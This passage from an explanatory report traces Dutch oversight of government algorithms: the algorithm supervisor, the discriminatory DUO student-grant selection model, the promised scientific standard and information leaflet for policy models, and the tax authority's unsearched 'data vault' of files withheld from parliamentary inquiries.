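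In November 2025 the interior ministry still expected that new high-risk systems would have to comply with those duties from 2 August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus has since postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). Van Baarle had wanted a Dutch duty by the end of 2023 so that the country would not have to wait for the EU.

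### A supervisor with few powers of its own

The coalition agreement of December 2021 also promised an algorithm supervisor to guard against discrimination, arbitrariness and secrecy. The government gave the job to the AP, where the algorithm supervision directorate (Directie Coördinatie Algoritmes) started work in January 2023. The government set aside €1 million for the first year, rising to €3.6 million a year from 2026, according to the design note of 22 December 2022 (Ministerie van BZK, 2022).

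The directorate looks for risks that cut across sectors, such as discrimination by similar algorithms in different agencies. It brings regulators together to share cases and tries to get them to interpret the rules the same way. The note gave it no new power to inspect or punish. The government would consider further instruments later, partly because they might need legislation. The AP as a whole can already impose fines under the GDPR when an algorithm processes personal data unlawfully, as it did over the benefits division's use of nationality. That power does not cover algorithms that use no personal data.

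The design was modest partly because the health inspectorate understands medical algorithms better than a general regulator would, and the financial markets authority knows more about trading systems. Many of the experts the ministry consulted thought no single body could supervise all algorithms. They also saw little use in a new complaints desk, because citizens already had too many to choose from.

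Members of parliament criticised the algorithm supervisor. In February 2023 Van Baarle said it did not supervise, and the CDA's Slootweg thought it was closer to a centre of expertise. Leijten suggested that the Court of Audit might be a better choice because it actually examined algorithms. In its 2022 audit, the Court had found that six of nine algorithms had inadequate controls on who could see the data. Computable reported that the AP's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, thought his authority had far too few staff. He had earlier asked for €100 million a year for the AP as a whole.

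In October 2024 the AP clarified the rules by advising the government on when agencies may use automated risk selection. Under this advice, agencies must check for discrimination before introducing a system and regularly while using it. An official with real influence must make any important decision, and the agency must tell the person affected that it used risk selection. The ministry admitted that agencies followed the advice to varying degrees. It promised parliament a study of their practice, with a response in the first quarter of 2026, but the response, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026), is dated 12 June.

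Van Huffelen expected the AP to share supervision under the AI Act with many other regulators, including the consumer and telecoms authorities. The postponement gives them more time to prepare, but until it ends they cannot enforce the high-risk rules.

### The student grants case

A test of the new oversight came within six months. DUO, the student grants agency, paid more to students who lived away from their parents and checked whether they really did. For about a decade, it used an algorithm to help choose whom to check, scoring students on their type of education, age and distance from their parents' address. Scores were higher for vocational students than for university students, and higher for students who lived close to their parents than for those who lived farther away.

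In June 2023 journalists revealed that DUO had accused a striking number of students with a migration background of fraud. The education minister then stopped the use of DUO's algorithm. In November 2024 the AP concluded that the algorithm was discriminatory and unlawful, and the government set aside €61 million to compensate more than 10,000 students.

So neither the register nor the new directorate revealed the problem, though this is partly excusable because both were only six months old. The AP's finding was still useful to the students, but the AP made it using its older powers under the GDPR.

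A register entry probably would not have exposed the problem sooner. DUO's algorithm did not use nationality, and an entry listing education, age and distance would have looked harmless to most readers. Klaver and his colleagues had warned about this kind of indirect discrimination in 2021. Researchers could measure this discrimination only by comparing DUO's selections with Statistics Netherlands data on students' migration background, which DUO did not have.

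## The standard for government models and the withheld files, 2024 to 2026

Omtzigt got a chance to turn his criticism of models into policy when his party, New Social Contract (NSC), entered government. NSC had won 20 of the 150 House seats in its first election, in November 2023. Omtzigt had ruled out governing with Geert Wilders's far-right PVV because parts of its programme conflicted with the constitution. But after months of talks, which he broke off once, NSC agreed in May 2024 to a coalition with the PVV, the liberal VVD and the farmers' party BBB. Omtzigt stayed in the House as party leader.

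The coalition agreement promised a scientific standard for the use of models and algorithms, and said both must be public and traceable. It also promised an information leaflet (*bijsluiter*, the sheet that comes with medicine) explaining what they are and are not meant for. The clause follows Omtzigt's 2021 lectures so closely that NSC probably wrote it. The lectures dealt only with policy models, so the clause went further by including algorithms.

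Omtzigt had asked for "far fewer models", but the cabinet's programme of September 2024 shifted the emphasis. Zsolt Szabó, the state secretary for digitalisation, later summarised it as promoting the use of models in policymaking, provided they were open and came with a leaflet.

### The motion of January 2025

The chance to hold the government to the clause came in a debate on *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), a report published by a parliamentary inquiry in February 2024. An inquiry is the House's most powerful instrument because it can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. This one looked at fraud policy and public services in general, whereas the 2020 committee had covered only childcare benefit. It reached a similar conclusion, that parliament, government and the courts had all failed the people they were supposed to protect.

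The House debated the report on 15 January 2025. That day Omtzigt and Six Dijkstra (2025), in *Motie van de leden Omtzigt en Six Dijkstra*, stated that the government often acts on abstract and sometimes secret models and on algorithms. They asked it to explain three things before April:

- how it would draw up the scientific standard;
- how it would make the requirement that models and algorithms be public and traceable enforceable;
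- how it would write the leaflet for models.

The House adopted the motion, according to *Beslisnota stand van zaken motie Omtzigt en Six Dijkstra* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025), an internal note requesting Szabó's approval of the government's reply. Omtzigt had voted for several motions on the Algorithm Register without signing any of them. He did sign this one, but it required little because the coalition had already promised the standard and the government could satisfy the motion by describing how it intended to proceed.

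Szabó (2025), in *Voortgang motie Omtzigt en Six Dijkstra over wetenschappelijke standaard*, did that on 9 May, more than a month late. He split the work between Leiden University, which would study how governments can validate and verify models and make them transparent, and a panel of academics, which would discuss how officials should choose a model. Szabó left the question of enforcement to the Leiden study, which he expected by the end of the year. In an accompanying note, his officials also promised a proposal for the leaflet by then.

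### What the experts said

The panel met on 13 June 2025 at a conference organised by Leiden University. The university's *Verslag van uitkomsten van het Data for Policy-panel* briefly summarises the discussion, so it records expert opinion and offers little evidence of its own.

The panel agreed with Omtzigt on several points. Its members thought that even scientifically strong models contain value judgements that users overlook. Energy models, for example, tend to focus on technology and cost and neglect who pays. The members also thought that policymakers are drawn to a single number, such as the reproduction rate of a virus, and then neglect knowledge that cannot be expressed as a number.

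The panel was less confident than Omtzigt about publication. It called transparency necessary but not sufficient for complex models, because publishing everything does not help people if even experts struggle to follow the model. An auditor may need the code, while a citizen who wants to contest a decision needs an understandable reason, some help and the name of whoever is responsible. The panel therefore wanted the leaflet to state the limits of a model's results as well as the technical details.

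This is a fair correction to Omtzigt's 2021 argument for publishing models. A parent who received a letter from the benefits division could not have done much with a scorecard. But it is a weak reason for secrecy, because a journalist could have understood the scorecard in an afternoon.

### Whether the standard exists

At the end of 2025 there was no standard or leaflet. The Ministerie van BZK reported in its letter of 18 December that Leiden had begun only that autumn and was still starting up the research on validation and transparency. In May Szabó had written as if that research were under way. The ministry now promised the complete study, including the standard, before the summer of 2026, but its letter contained no proposal for a leaflet. It remains unclear whether Leiden delivered the standard on time.

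The same letter reported a delay to another proposal by Omtzigt and Six Dijkstra, for central supervision of state secrets. The government had commissioned outside research and now expected to give its full response in the last quarter of 2026.

By then the motion had lost its sponsors. Omtzigt left parliament in May 2025, the month of Szabó's letter. The cabinet fell in June when the PVV withdrew, and NSC's ministers left the caretaker government in August. In October the party lost all its seats, so it had no members in the House to ask about the standard.

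### What a useful leaflet would say

The risk classification model shows what a leaflet could add. A register entry describes what an algorithm is for. A leaflet would also rule out uses, and the benefits division did use its scores for something else: staff sometimes added them as background to the files of group fraud investigations. An honest leaflet from 2014 might have read as follows, with invented figures:

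> This model ranks applications for childcare benefit so that staff can first check those most likely to contain mistakes. Staff must not use a score to decide whether a parent is entitled to benefit, to accuse anyone of fraud or to support an investigation that began with a tip. A high score means an application resembles earlier ones that staff judged incorrect. Some of those judgements may have been wrong. Of the last 100 applications staff checked, 30 contained an error, and 3 of those errors were deliberate. Nobody has tested whether the model treats Dutch and non-Dutch parents equally.

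The leaflet's figures matter most because an official who sees only a score of 0.9 may take it for a 90% chance of fraud. She would learn from the leaflet that 97 of the 100 parents had not cheated. A parent's lawyer could also quote it if a score turned up in a fraud file.

But a leaflet depends on an honest author and on someone to enforce it, so the motion's second request was the most important.

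### The data vault

On 15 April 2026 two state secretaries for finance, Eelco Eerenberg and Sandra Palmen, told the House that the inquiry behind *Blind voor mens en recht* had not received all the documents it should have. Their letter, *Brief van de staatssecretarissen van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026), disclosed that the tax authority had a closed archive of at least 64 million unsorted files, the data vault (*datakluis*). Nobody had searched it for the inquiry, for the 2020 committee or for the investigations into the FSV list.

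The vault began as a privacy measure. By 2019 the tax authority was far behind on deleting old personal data, as the GDPR required, and on identifying the files it had to keep under the Archives Act. It moved old files from shared network drives into a store that staff could not open, and planned to sort them later. The government told the House about the vault twice in 2019.

BDO (2026), an accountancy firm that the finance ministry hired to reconstruct events, explained how officials lost track of the files. Software selected them by criteria such as age, regardless of content, and left a small web page in the old folder linking to each original. The directorates that had produced the files were supposed to plan how to sort them, but some never did. When customs and the benefits division separated from the tax authority, it became even harder to tell who was responsible for what.

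Suppose an official wrote a Word memo in 2014 about choosing childminding agencies to investigate, and the software moved it to the vault in 2019. In 2022 the tax authority searched its drives on the inquiry's behalf for Word, Excel, PowerPoint, PDF and plain text files. The search would have missed the memo because it was no longer on the drives, and ignored the web page because it was the wrong file type, so the committee would not have known that anything was missing.

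In May 2020 the finance ministry reported its own tax authority to the police over the benefits scandal. To preserve evidence, staff created a second store of files by copying the mailboxes and network drives of 1,020 employees who had worked on benefits. BDO found no sign that anyone used the copies afterwards, and nobody searched them for the inquiry.

### How many files, and about what

The size of the vault is uncertain. In July 2026 the state secretaries put it at about 25 million files, without explaining the difference from the reported 64 million (Ministerie van Financiën, *Datakluis*, 2026). About 19 million would be readable once the tax authority had indexed them, and at least 4 million more were mostly packed inside zip files.

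News reports also linked more of the files to the benefits scandal than the official documents did. Nieuws.nl's *Twijfels in Kamer over onderzoek Financiën naar datakluis* (2026) described tens of millions of documents about the scandal. According to the July letter, the folders of the former benefits directorate hold about 200,000 files, less than 1% of the total. Other directorates probably kept files on the scandal too, since the fraud investigations involved several parts of the tax authority, but nobody has counted them.

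Even the state secretaries have been inconsistent about what the vault held. In April they wrote that samples had confirmed it held documents the inquiry should have received but did not, along with others it did receive. In August, in *Antwoord Kamervragen over datakluis*, Eerenberg and Palmen-Schlangen (2026) repeated this in one answer to members of parliament, but wrote in another only that the vault might contain such documents. The April statement is probably more reliable, because in August they also cited a memo of 7 April, with a legal analysis from February, as confirming it.

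### Who knew

In June 2022, an employee of the tax authority emailed twice to ask what would happen to the vault in the search conducted for the inquiry. BDO found that staff had raised the question several times, but it found no answer and no resulting change in the search. At the time, staff were mainly concerned with meeting the inquiry's deadlines.

The vault resurfaced in July 2025, when archivists noticed folder names that seemed relevant to the inquiry. Palmen heard about it by telephone at the end of that month. Her then colleague for taxation read a memo about it on 8 August, and Palmen read the same memo on 17 August. The House did not hear about the discovery for another eight months.

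The state secretaries explained that the memo did not yet confirm that the vault held documents for the inquiry, and that they wanted to inform the House as fully and carefully as possible. Samples settled that question at the end of 2025. The ministry's legal analysis is dated 6 February 2026, and the accompanying memo to the state secretaries is dated 7 April. But the tax authority could have told the House in August 2025 that it had an archive it might have failed to search, even without knowing what was inside. Palmen was in an awkward position because she had helped keep the House waiting after her own warning about the CAF 11 case had stayed hidden for three years.

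### Omtzigt and Leijten's criticism

Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, who had both left politics by then, responded in the summer of 2026. In an interview reported in NPO Radio 1's *Omtzigt over de achtergehouden documenten toeslagenschandaal*, Omtzigt called it one of the gravest scandals in Dutch democracy. He said the tax authority should have sorted the files in 2019. He also said the government had broken the Open Government Act and Article 68 of the constitution, and had probably committed a crime.

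His constitutional argument is fairly strong. Eerenberg and Palmen accepted that leaving out the vault could conflict with Article 68, the inquiry act and the Open Government Act, depending on what each request covered and what the files contain. The criminal accusation is harder to prove because it requires intent. The state secretaries had already expressed regret in April, but wrote that there was no sign that anyone had ignored the vault on purpose. In August they apologised again and acknowledged that the omission looked bad after the benefits scandal, but still said there was no indication that the files had been withheld deliberately.

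Leijten objected that the finance ministry had commissioned the investigation into itself. The ministry chose BDO because the firm had never investigated anything for the tax authority before. However, the ministry supplied the list of people to interview, the interviews were voluntary, and BDO worked from documents that the ministry, the tax authority and the interviewees provided or that were already public. It spoke to 29 of the 32 people on the final list.

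Omtzigt also complained that governments smother scandals by publishing reports during the recess. The state secretaries had promised BDO's findings before the summer recess. They received the report on 6 July and sent it to the House on 10 July, just after the recess had begun. They said they had to take it to the cabinet first, and a four-day delay is weak evidence that they chose the timing deliberately.

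One of Omtzigt's motions may help preserve the files. It led the government to designate the benefits scandal as a subject whose records from 2005 to mid-2021 it must keep permanently, so any relevant document in the vault should go into the permanent archive. The general halt on destroying paper records that the tax authority promised in 2020 ended in March 2024, except at the benefits authority, where it still applies.

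### Complaint, debate and the December documents

At the end of August 2026 a lawyer filed a criminal complaint on behalf of hundreds of parents and business owners. The complaint accuses officials at the finance ministry, the tax authority and the benefits authority of withholding or embezzling evidence, according to Dagblad010's *Gedupeerde ouders en ondernemers doen aangifte vanwege datakluis* (2026). Embezzling evidence carries a maximum sentence of four and a half years.

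In the House on 10 September, the Socialist leader Jimmy Dijk urged the ministry to file its own complaint. Eerenberg refused while it was uncertain whether anyone had withheld documents deliberately, according to Nieuws.nl's *Eerenberg* (2026). Van Eijk and Grinwis (2026) asked for a careful and transparent legal assessment of the follow-up investigation in *Motie van het lid Van Eijk c.s*. The government had meanwhile asked Senna Maatoug, a former GroenLinks member of parliament, to chair an outside commission on the contents of the vault. It planned to let the commission see confidential tax records and report directly to the House.

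Two people had asked whether they were on the tax authority's blacklists. On 30 September the Council of State ruled that the finance minister had to make a new decision on their request, partly because he had not searched the vault and other closed stores (Raad van State, *Minister van Financiën moet nieuw besluit nemen op AVG-verzoek*, 2026). In June the same court had seen no reason to delay another case because of the vault.

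On 4 December the government announced that it was releasing internal documents under the Open Government Act. *Openbaarmaking van documenten over de datakluis* (1848.nl, 2026) reproduces a letter about documents that cover when the House was informed. A second letter on 1848.nl is about whether to share files from the vault.

RTL Nieuws then reported, based on documents obtained under the act, that officials had deliberately kept the discovery from the inspectorate for government records. Joop's *En maar blijven liegen*, an article on a broadcaster's opinion site, relays the details. In late September 2025 officials discussed whether to tell the inspectorate, which had the benefits authority under extra supervision. The advice was to leave the vault out of a letter and phone the inspectorate only when the matter was about to become public. The inspectorate found out in April 2026. The state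 secretaries' letter that month fits this account, since it says they had informed the inspectorate, but it gives no date.

BDO stated that it drew no conclusions about anyone's conduct and left those to the reader, so Joop is wrong to add that BDO had already reached the same conclusion in July. BDO's statement also weakens the ministry's defence, because the state secretaries cited BDO's report in August as showing no deliberate withholding.

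If RTL's account is right, officials chose to stay silent in 2025. That is not evidence that anyone hid the vault from the inquiry in 2022, when different people may have been involved. The unanswered emails are more relevant to the criminal complaint, but they could reflect either negligence or intent.

### What the gap means for the reforms

The inquiry and the 2020 committee both reached their conclusions without the files in the vault. Whatever those files contain, findings based on documents that investigators had still stand. For example, the AP saw the scorecard that gave extra points for not being Dutch. Conclusions based on an absence of documents are weaker. The AP could confirm the nationality indicator only from March 2016 because it found no records of the model's earlier training. Such records might be in the vault, or they might never have existed.

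The case for proportionate repayment is based on the law, court rulings and what happened to parents, so it does not depend on the missing memos. The memos are more likely to weaken the case for reforms to how officials selected people, because parliament may have misunderstood who chose which parents and why. The tax authority plans to repeat the inquiry's searches on the vault, which should show how many relevant documents the committee missed. Members of parliament will then have to judge whether any of those documents would have changed the committee's recommendations.

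Whatever the files contain, the affair shows that the promised standard would be hard to meet. A model is traceable only if someone can find the records of how staff built and used it, and the tax authority had stored millions of files where its own search could not find them.

In November 2026 the AP found that the tax authority failed on ten of the twelve points it checked, according to Dagblad010's *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (2026). The tax authority could not show that people were meaningfully involved in decisions that used algorithms, and it did too little to prevent discrimination in automated selection. A spokesperson said it would take several more years to get data protection in order everywhere.
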